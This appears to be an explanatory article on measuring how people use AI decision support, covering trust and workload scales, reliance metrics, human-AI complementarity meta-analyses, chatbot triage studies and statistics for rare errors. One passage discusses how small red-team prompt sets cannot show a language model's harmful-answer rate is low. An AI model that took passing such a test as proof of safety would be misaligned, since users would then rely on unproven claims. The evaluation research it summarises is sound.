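The System Usability Scale has ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use" and "I found the system unnecessarily complex". Users rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Positive and negative statements alternate, so the scorer subtracts 1 from the rating of each positive statement and subtracts the rating of each negative statement from 5. The scorer then adds the results and multiplies the sum by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100.

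This score looks like a percentage but is not one. A user who hurries through and ticks 5 for every statement gets 50, the same as someone who ticks 3 throughout. The scale also does little to show what needs fixing, and none of its statements is about whether the system's advice is right.

In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance on scales from 0 to 100. In the full version, they also compare the six items in pairs and choose which contributed more to their workload. Each item's weight is the number of times they chose it. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a plain average of the ratings.

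The choice can matter. Suppose a nurse gives these ratings and weights:

| | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 |
| Performance | 40 | 3 |
| Effort | 60 | 2 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

The plain average is 48 and the weighted average is 63. There is no agreed limit for either figure above which work becomes unsafe. People also make mistakes on the performance scale because it runs from good to poor, so someone who thinks they did well should give a low number. Even an accurate low score can be a sign of a problem, because following every alert without checking it takes very little effort.

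Test pilots often rate workload with a single number on the Bedford scale, which starts at 1 for "workload insignificant". Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) points out that pilot ratings depend on the pilot's skill and alertness as well as the aircraft. An unusually skilled crew would therefore give a demanding system low workload ratings. The magazine adds that nobody has yet developed a scale specifically for testing aircraft with AI.

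Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, tests it with facts. The researcher freezes a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens and asks questions, then compares the answers with what was true in the simulation. On the staged hospital shift, the questions might be:

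- Which patient has the fastest heart rate?
- Whose condition is getting worse?
- Who will probably need a doctor within the hour?

SAGAT has the great advantage of not depending on people's opinions of their own awareness. But the freezes interrupt the work, and participants may start memorising details they expect to be asked about. Nurses can also score poorly if they remember few numbers because they know exactly where to find them. Each job needs its own set of good questions, and a simulation that can stop and restart is expensive.

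### Two trust questionnaires

The trust scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) is a de facto standard, according to *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó and colleagues, 2025). People rate twelve statements from 1 to 7, including "The system is deceptive", "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system". The researcher reverses the scores for the negative statements and usually averages all twelve.

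Words such as "deceptive" fit a person better than a sepsis alert. The five negative statements come first, which may influence the later answers. The statement about familiarity is a more serious problem. If a nurse's answer to it rises from 1 to 7 over a month and their other answers stay the same, their trust score rises by half a point. That is more than the 0.44-point difference between the two face-matching versions that the airport officers tested.

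Eric Chancey and colleagues developed a scale that follows Lee and See's division of trust into performance, process and purpose. Users answer questions about, for example, whether the system performs reliably and whether they understand how it behaves. Separate scores for the three parts are more useful to a designer than a single total. But one question is, in effect, whether the user would believe the advice without being certain it was correct. Agreement raises the trust score, although in a nurse faced with a doubtful alert it could be a sign of over-reliance.

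Many researchers write their own questions instead. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collected examples that range from "Do you trust in AI?" to whether people trusted a system to grade injuries correctly. Because the injury question concerns a particular task, researchers can compare the answers with how well the system did that task, which they cannot do with opinions of AI in general.

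### What moves a trust rating

In a vignette study, people read short descriptions of situations and say how they would respond. The researcher varies details of the descriptions to see which change the answers. A 2026 vignette study of 275 Spanish health professionals found that familiarity, team consensus and explanations affected trust far more than the system's stated accuracy.

Other studies also link greater trust to familiarity and explanations. Astobiza, Ortega Lozano and Alonso (2025), in *Perceptions of health care perceptions regarding trust in medical artificial intelligence*, surveyed 165 health professionals and students in Spain and found that those more familiar with technology tended to trust medical AI more. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, adding AI-written explanations to charts about a model raised average trust from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale.

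If stated accuracy has little effect on trust, users could give an accurate system and a much less accurate one almost the same trust rating. They could even rate the less accurate system higher if it had better explanations and enthusiastic early users. Trust ratings are therefore weak evidence of trustworthiness, and a buyer should not use them to choose between products.

The professionals may have been reasonable. Epic's first sepsis model did much worse at Michigan than its developer had reported, so a clinician has good reason to discount a supplier's accuracy figure. A team that has used a system for months may know more about it than anyone could learn from the brochure. But ten colleagues who agree because they all heard the same success story provide little more evidence than one.

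Health workers do say that reliability matters to them. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies, 16 of them purely qualitative, and identified eight themes, including clinical reliability, training, usability and control over the tool. This is compatible with the Spanish result, since people may care about errors they have seen and still pay little attention to a percentage in a description. The review's recommendations aim to increase trust, but that is right only where people trust a system less than they should.

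Amengual-Alcover and colleagues describe a way to compare users' trust with the quality of the advice, in which assessors sort outputs by whether they were right and whether the user trusted them. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a nurse trusts 75 of the right outputs and 15 of the wrong ones. Of the 90 outputs the nurse trusted, 83 per cent were right, which is hardly better than the 80 per cent they would get by trusting everything. A general trust rating of 6 out of 7 would not show this. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues also want assessors to test explanations before asking users about them, because trust in an explanation has no value if the explanation misrepresents how the model reached its output.

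### What a vignette leaves out

Vignettes are cheap, and they let researchers change one detail while keeping the rest the same, which makes them a good way to study what influences an attitude. But a professional who reads that a system is "90 per cent accurate" has not experienced its errors. The Spanish result concerns stated accuracy, and trust might respond much more strongly to errors that people experience.

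The system described in a vignette may not exist. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* deliberately avoided tying its vignettes to a particular model, so that its results would not apply to only one product. This makes sense for the study's purpose, but nobody can check whether the physicians' confidence was too high or too low. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* studied patients' trust in doctors who use AI, and its vignettes did not specify what the AI had advised or whether the doctor agreed. The paper acknowledges that such agreement influences trust, and that its scenarios lacked the complexity of real consultations.

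Some study designs come closer to real use. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 68 nurses and physicians to accept or reject the recommendation in each of 21 vignettes and to rate their trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) let 123 participants experience an assistant's quality for themselves. They first answered general questions alone, then had four introductory trials with a helpful, mixed or unhelpful assistant, followed by a final trial. Neither design reproduces a busy ward, where a nurse may have several patients waiting and will have to answer for a mistake.

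### Combining evidence from the same person

Interviews can show why people gave a rating, as long as the interviewer doesn't suggest the answer. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that explanations increased several participants' trust, but one of them had only answered "Yes" when the moderator asked whether the explanations had helped to improve trust. It would have been better to ask what the participant thought of the explanations. Another participant said they trusted the system and were not sceptical at all, but also admitted that they had not understood its advice at first, which a questionnaire about trust would have missed.

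The Pentagon framework recommends linking behaviour, survey answers and interviews from the same person. If testers watch one group, survey a second and interview a third, they cannot tell whose misunderstanding led to which mistake. The table shows what linked data might look like for three nurses on the staged hospital shift. Each saw 20 alerts, five of which were wrong because they were based on old blood pressure readings.

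| | Trust (1 to 7) | Right alerts followed | Wrong alerts followed | What the nurse said afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 6 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 5 | Thought the time on the screen was when the patient was last measured, but it was when the software calculated the score |
| Nurse B | 3 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 5 | Suspected that the readings were old but had no time to take new ones |
| Nurse C | 6 | 15 of 15 | 1 of 5 | Looked up the latest reading in the record before acting |

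Nurses A and C have the same trust score but behave very differently. Nurse B behaves just as Nurse A does but for a different reason, and a better label would help only A. The interviews can also mislead, because people sometimes invent a tidy reason for what they did. A recording of the screen could confirm whether Nurse C opened the record.

Linked data can also show when confidence rises without a matching improvement in decisions. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) combined performance, ratings and interviews from clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. With the system, their confidence rose significantly but their diagnostic accuracy did not. The researchers see an advantage in clinicians being able to "decouple their confidence from the model's raw accuracy" by checking its reasoning. Checking is better than blind acceptance,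 but confidence that rises without accuracy may be overconfidence, unless the clinicians had been too unsure before. The study was small and could have missed an improvement in accuracy.

Comparing answers from different people at different times can mislead. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) reports that the share of participants with low trust in clinical AI fell from 20.7 per cent (six of 29) to 9.1 per cent (two of 22) over a series of workshops. The researchers did not match each person's answers before and after, so the fall could be due to who filled in the second questionnaire. They sensibly put more weight on the comments. Early on, participants wanted to know a system's sources and whether AI was involved. Later, they also asked for audit trails, documentation and human oversight.

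### From a finding to a changed requirement

Participants in those workshops also sorted cards to show which kinds of information about a system they considered essential. In a later session, they rated concrete solutions as not acceptable, in need of rework or satisfactory, which the researchers scored as 0, 1 and 2. The researchers counted a solution as acceptable without changes if its average score was above 1.5. They included 147 solutions in this analysis. A developer could use such ratings to decide which solutions to build, revise or drop, but not to determine whether any of them would improve a clinician's decisions.

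For the hypothetical hospital, the staged shift calls for changes to a requirement that the team thought it had settled. Its analysis of possible failures had led it to require the age of the oldest reading on the screen. The prototype showed only the time of the calculation, so it failed that requirement, and Nurse A's mistake shows why this matters. But Nurse B would have followed the wrong alerts even with the correct age on display. The team might therefore revise the requirement as follows:

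| Version | Requirement | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The screen must show the age of the oldest reading behind the score | Inspect the screen |
| Revised | If a reading is more than four hours old, the system must withhold the score and ask an available colleague for a new reading | Stage another shift with old readings, and count how often a nurse acts on one |

The four-hour limit needs a clinical reason, and senior staff have to decide how many failures they will accept. The team should also repeat the workload questionnaire and include the colleagues who take the extra readings, since the change may only shift the work to them. The second test needs new participants because Nurses A, B and C now know what to look for. Even if 12 new nurses all avoided the mistake, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as one in five.

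## Do the person and the system decide better together?

On the staged hospital shift, all three nurses followed all 15 correct alerts. The alerts may have helped, or the nurses may have noticed the same patients without them. To find out which, researchers have people decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. They also score the system on its own, because advice can improve a person's decisions while the person and system together still perform worse than the system alone.

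### Deciding twice

A participant studies a case and gives an answer, then sees the system's advice and either keeps or changes that answer. Researchers call this a judge-advisor system, with the person as the judge.

Imagine a nurse who says whether each of 100 patients needs a doctor. The nurse's first answer and the system's advice are both right for 60 patients. Only the nurse is right for 10, only the system is right for 20, and neither is right for the last 10. Alone, the nurse would get 70 right and the system 80.

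Two proportions describe what the nurse does with the advice:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person holds firm.

If the nurse has a RAIR of 0.6 and an RSR of 0.7, and changes no other answers, the pair's score is:

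60 + (0.6 × 20) + (0.7 × 10) = 79

With the system's advice, the nurse got nine more answers right, but following the system every time would have added ten. The nurse had some ability to tell good advice from bad, switching to the system's answer in 60 per cent of the cases where switching was right and 30 per cent of those where it was wrong. That ability is not enough for complementarity when the system is more accurate than the person. With the same RSR, this nurse would need a RAIR above 0.65 to beat the system.

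Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that without a person's first answer, given before they see the advice, nobody can separate reliance on the advice from agreement that would have happened anyway. But asking for that answer can change what people do, because someone who has just committed to an answer may defend it. On a real ward, by contrast, the alert often arrives before the nurse has thought about the patient.

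### Three ways to score the same answers

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. Researchers label them in three ways. The last column shows how often each outcome occurs in the nurse's 100 cases.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 10 |
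| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 7 |
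| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 60 |

The system was wrong about 20 patients, and the nurse's final answer was also wrong for 13 of them. Traditional scoring leaves out the nurse's first answer, so it gives an over-reliance rate of 65 per cent in the cases with wrong advice, even though the nurse had already been wrong about 10 of the 13 before seeing any advice.

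Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view in 2023 to deal with this problem. It covers only the four outcomes in which either the person's first answer or the system's advice was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) summarise these outcomes. The view's drawback is that it leaves out cases in which the advice confirms a mistake. For example, a nurse who misjudged a patient but was unsure might have gone back to check if the system had not agreed.

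The dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues also proposed in 2023, labels all eight outcomes according to whether the technology's influence was good or bad. Some of the labels are confusing. For example, a nurse who corrects a mistake after reading good advice has shown "beneficial over-reliance", even though most people would consider it sensible to follow the advice.

This view comes with two odds ratios. "Detrimental algorithmic aversion" compares the odds of keeping a wrong answer despite right advice with the odds of correcting it. "Automation bias" compares the odds of dropping a right answer for wrong advice with the odds of keeping it. For the nurse, they are:

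aversion = (8/92) ÷ (12/88) = 0.64

automation bias = (3/97) ÷ (7/93) = 0.41

Both are below 1, so the advice did more good than harm. The same 100 answers therefore look poor under traditional scoring and fairly good under the dominance view, and neither result shows that the pair did worse than the system. Researchers should publish the eight counts, since anyone can calculate the other figures from them.

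### What the experiments have in common

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, not just trust scales. Ten studies took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

Even when studies use the same term, they may calculate it differently. In the review's list of formulas, over-reliance is the number of right answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by the number of cases in which they first disagreed with the system. By that formula, the nurse's rate is 3 out of 30, or 10 per cent, instead of 65 per cent. A reader comparing rates of over-reliance from two studies needs to know what each study divided by.

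In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people, mostly crowd workers recruited online. Seven studies used a simulated system instead of a real model. The results are a weak guide to decisions on a hospital ward, because nurses might respond differently from lay people. They might do better because they know enough to spot bad advice, or worse because they are confident enough to reject good advice.

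Attempts to improve how people rely on a system's advice had mixed results. Making people think before they accept advice tended to help. Showing them the system's uncertainty, or explaining its advice with examples or important features, generally had no effect. Casolin and colleagues found no benefit from either type of explanation in their own experiment with 274 people. Explanations that included examples seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret, but were also associated with more reliance on wrong advice.

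### Following too seldom, or in the wrong cases

By traditional scoring, the nurse over-relied on the system in 13 cases and under-relied on it in only 8, which suggests that the nurse should follow the system less. But the system alone did better than the two together, which suggests the opposite.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed this contradiction in published research. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the system. For the nurse, that is 15 out of 30, or 50 per cent. They then compare the person with a rational decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers, knows how often the person and the system are each right about cases of that kind, and chooses the answer more likely to be right.

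To apply this to the nurse, suppose that many of the system's mistakes come from old blood pressure readings:

| Disagreements | System right | Nurse right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 patients with recent readings | 18 | 2 |
| 10 patients with old readings | 2 | 8 |

A rational decision-maker would follow the system for all 20 patients with recent readings and the nurse for the other 10. That is a reliance level of 67 per cent, so the nurse under-relied. The comparison then needs four scores:

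| Score | Meaning | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The better of the nurse and the system alone | 80 |
| Benchmark | The rational decision-maker's score | 86 |
| Constrained benchmark | The rational decision-maker's score if they must follow the system in exactly 15 disagreements, as the nurse did | 82 |
| Actual | The nurse with the system | 79 |

The constrained decision-maker uses all 15 on patients with recent readings and can expect 13.5 right answers from them. The nurse's own answers can be expected to add 0.5 from the other five patients with recent readings and 8 from those with old ones. With the 60 cases in which both were right, the expected total is 82 right answers.

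Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is the most that a perfect combination could add:

reliance loss = (86 − 82) / 6 = 0.67

discrimination loss = (82 − 79) / 6 = 0.50

The nurse lost four right answers by following the system too rarely (the reliance loss) and three by following it for the wrong patients (the discrimination loss). Telling the nurse how accurate the system is might reduce the first loss, while showing the age of each reading would help with the second. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a change aimed at one loss will probably affect the other.

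They applied the method to three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had led to over-reliance. People did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have made almost no difference.

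In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers. No explanation could have produced much complementarity, and a pilot test could have shown this. In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the advice had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss, which confirms that asking for a first answer affects the result.

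The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. Guo and colleagues' main estimates assume that the decision-maker could have known the right choice in each case, so they set the benchmark too high. If two people guess at random on yes-or-no questions, at least one of them will be right 75 per cent of the time, but someone choosing between their guesses can still expect to score only 50 per cent. The researchers repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which avoids this problem, and reached the same conclusions. The method also assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the system's, so it does not suit a doctor who settles on a dose between the two.

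### What participants need to know

Comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has information they were never given is unfair. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) think that many researchers make this comparison. Hullman and Hartline also worked on the benchmark. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast has not made a mistake if the day turns out dry. Researchers should judge the choice by what the person knew and by how much getting wet matters compared with carrying an umbrella.

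Participants therefore need to know the possible outcomes, their options and how the researchers will score their decisions, and they need enough information to work out how likely each outcome is. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI advice published between 2018 and 2021. In 39, the task had a right answer and some uncertainty about it. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment.

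A common fault was to tell people a model's accuracy in earlier tests and then show them cases on which its accuracy was different. The airport officers who tested Facewise were in a similar position, because nobody had told them how poor its advice was on the difficult images. They could hardly have known how much to rely on it.

The objection also applies to RAIR and RSR, which score each choice by its outcome. Because even the best choice sometimes turns out wrong, a rational decision-maker in the nurse's place would have a RAIR of 0.9 and an RSR of 0.8, and would need luck to score 1 on both.

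Some object that real nurses bring knowledge and goals to their work that no instruction sheet can cover, so an experiment that spells everything out becomes artificial. Hullman and colleagues answer that if researchers leave gaps in the instructions, they are partly testing whether participants' guesses match their own. They suggest recording participants' unaided answers so that the analysis can include what participants already know. Another objection is that people do not calculate like rational agents. Hullman and colleagues agree, and say they use the rational agent as a standard of comparison, not as a prediction. Others worry that a fixed scoring rule suppresses differences in what people value, but an unclear task is a poor way to study those differences because some of the variation will come from confusion.

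Hullman and colleagues also concede that a randomised experiment with an underspecified task can still show that advice made people more accurate. A hospital deciding whether to introduce an alert mainly needs to know whether nurses are more accurate with it under realistic conditions. It needs an experiment with a fully specified task if it wants to explain why the nurses and the alert together fell short, especially before attributing the shortfall to the nurses.

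### How often pairs beat the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Most of the AI in them was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for experiments with generative AI, using AI agents to search, read and analyse. The figures in the table are Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive figure means the human-AI pair did better.

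| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 370 | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35, from 171 results |

On average, then, AI advice helps people, but the person and the system together do worse than the better of the two alone. A developer who compares the pair only with the unaided person can correctly report an improvement and miss the shortfall. Most of the results in the 2026 analysis allow only that comparison.

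In the 2024 analysis, much depended on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (+0.46), and when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (−0.54). One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on both of these:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
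| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly.

Results vary widely around these averages. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23. In the 2026 analysis, the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, and the 171 results may come from unusual experiments. Both analyses are also slightly unfair to the pair, because they pick the better partner after seeing the scores, which favours whichever was lucky, while a hospital has to choose beforehand.

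In some recent experiments, people and AI have achieved complementarity, meaning that they did better together than either did alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managing stock with advice from a language model scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of the person and the model working separately. All three setups also included the output of a conventional planning algorithm. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself, so they were not simply copying its answers.

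Other combinations have failed despite plenty of room for improvement. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested rules for choosing between a person's answer and a model's. On one set of 717 items, unaided people were right 46.1 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 53.4 per cent. None of the rules did better than Sonnet, although always picking the right answer when either had it would have scored 70.4 per cent. Part of that gap is due to luck, which no rule could exploit, as with the two people guessing.

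Dividing the work may be more promising than having both partners answer every question. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this does not prove that the division caused the improvement. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield, with a computer model standing in for the human operator. Changing only the operator's role significantly changed the results, even though the AI was equally good throughout. Another approach is to give people information they are not already using. *ComplLLM* (2026) describes a way to train a language model to find such information in text.

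### Medical advice for the public

Patients also use chatbots to decide whether to see a doctor. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios and asked them to imagine being ill. Participants named the conditions they might have and chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

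| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group did significantly better than the people with chatbots at naming a relevant condition, and about as well at choosing the level of care. People with chatbots therefore failed even the easier test, which is to do better than people without the system.

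Information was lost in both directions between the users and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, well below their score when they had the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read, the user's first message left out important details. Users then did little to filter the models' suggestions. On average, a model mentioned about two conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were relevant. Of the conditions that users listed at the end, 39 per cent were relevant. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

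The scores for the models alone need careful reading because Bean and colleagues gave the models a complete description that doctors had helped to write, whereas an ordinary patient does not know which symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) criticises medical tests of LLMs in general for starting after someone has put the problem into words. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Getting the right details from the patient is a large part of diagnosis, and tests that supply those details do not measure it.

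Simulated patients were a poor substitute for human participants because they did better overall and their results in each scenario did not reliably predict how people would do. The human participants were only imagining their symptoms, though, and someone in pain might describe them more fully or less clearly.

### Whether stronger models change the result

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and people now use much stronger models. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better.

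Later tests of newer systems have not settled this question. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) replies that the format of such tests affects how often a model appears to fail. Both studies used written cases without human users, so neither measured how well people decide with the tool's help.

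There is some evidence that a better model helps people less than its own scores suggest. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, GPT-4o did far better alone than Llama-3.1-8B, a small and relatively weak model, but the difference was much smaller when people worked with them. Neither model is close to the current best, however, and a stronger one might help in ways that these could not, for example by asking about symptoms the user forgot to mention.

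A better model could improve the pair's decisions but make complementarity harder to achieve. Suppose the hospital's new system gets 95 of the 100 patients right, while the nurse alone would still get 70 right. Both are right about 68, only the nurse about 2, only the system about 27, and neither about 3. If the nurse's RAIR and RSR stay the same, the pair's score rises from 79 to about 86, but the shortfall against the system alone grows from one patient to about nine. The nurse might come to follow the better system more often, which would narrow the gap. It would be much harder to tell whether the nurse could still catch the system's mistakes, because there would be only two patients in 100 whom the nurse alone gets right. This is one reason researchers often plant extra errors.

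## How can a system be assessed when errors are rare, costly or hard to recognise?

The hospital's improved system gives wrong advice about 5 patients in 100, so a nurse would see a mistake every few shifts. If a system failed once in 10,000 cases, a nurse could work with it for years without seeing a mistake, and a test could easily end without one. Assessors can introduce errors on purpose, but people may behave differently when errors are frequent. For some decisions, errors are also hard to recognise because experts disagree about which answers are wrong.

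### How many clean cases are enough

If a system fails in a proportion p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is:

(1 − p)^n

If a system fails with probability p in each case, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases drops to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. An assessor who sees no failures in n cases can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised doctors to remember this rule when they read that an operation has had no complications.

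To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, an assessor needs to test about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number needed rises to about 47,000. Even at that rate, a hospital that uses the system for 50,000 patients a year would see about five failures annually, which may be too many if each one could kill a patient.

Many tests are far smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the arithmetic to sets of prompts that developers use to check language models for harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73 per cent chance of giving none on a set of 313. The largest set in the paper has 2,100 prompts, and a model that gives no harmful answers on it could still have a rate of about 1 in 700.

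The rule also assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble those the system will meet. Thirty thousand scores from 300 patients are not independent. If the system fails on a patient with an unusual heart rhythm, it will probably fail on that patient repeatedly, so the evidence is closer to 300 cases and the bound is closer to 1 in 100.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to relying on an upper bound alone, because assessors usually know more than the test result and a deliberately cautious figure can lead to bad decisions later. A hospital with 300 clean cases might treat the upper bound of 1 per cent as the true failure rate and reject a system that is much safer than its present practice. The argument is good when similar systems have a long record. With a new kind of system, the prior information may be little more than the developer's optimism,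 so the assessor should report the upper bound as well as the estimate that uses this information.

Tests with users yield even fewer errors to study. If advice is wrong 1 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of participants who see 50 cases will see no errors. A hundred nurses each seeing 50 cases would encounter about 50 errors in total, and some of those would concern patients whom the nurse had already misjudged. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with 5,264 observations. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and only 12 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an error. That is reassuring about this tool, but 12 events are too few to show which pathologists or samples are most at risk.

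Researchers can also mistake an absence of errors for good behaviour. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment on how AI models respond when their tools occasionally fail. The experiment was too small to produce any tool failures at the three lowest failure rates, so the 90 groups of trials at those rates provided no evidence of how the models respond to them.

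### Producing errors on purpose

Assessors have several ways to get more errors out of a test of affordable size. The table applies them to the hospital alert.

| Method | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Show "low risk" for a patient who has sepsis | The errors may not resemble the system's own |
| Enriched case set | Use old blood pressure readings for half the patients, when the real share is 5 per cent | The raw results exaggerate the error rate |
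| Stress scenario | Cut off the data feed during a busy shift | Staging it is expensive and gives no failure rate |
| Test outside the intended conditions | Give a system built for adults the records of children | There is no end to the possible conditions |

For an enriched set, the assessor can correct the error rate afterwards. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to re-weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs in use. If the alert is wrong for 20 per cent of patients with old readings and 1 per cent of the others, its error rate on the enriched set is 10.5 per cent. On the ward it would be:

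(0.05 × 20%) + (0.95 × 1%) = 1.95%

This works only if the hospital knows that the real share is 5 per cent. It corrects the model's figure but not the behaviour of the nurses in the test, because they saw an error in one case in ten.

Planting errors gives the assessor the most control, but the result depends largely on which errors are chosen. Nurses will easily reject an alert about a patient who is sitting up and eating lunch, but they may accept a plausible alert based on a faulty reading. The safest approach is to collect mistakes the system has made on stored cases and plant those.

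Stress scenarios and tests outside the intended conditions are better for finding failures than for estimating how often they occur. For example, it would have been well worth testing a Patriot battery with a scenario in which a friendly aircraft with broken identification equipment descends towards it, even though nobody could say how often that would happen. A system used outside its intended conditions should often give no advice. If a system is intended for adults, an assessor should therefore check whether it detects that a patient is a child, as well as whether its score happens to be right.

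### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got error-free recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

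Three doctors, who did not know which group had written each answer, marked the diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the next steps. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent and the group with flawed advice 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. It may have been wider among doctors who read the advice, since only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

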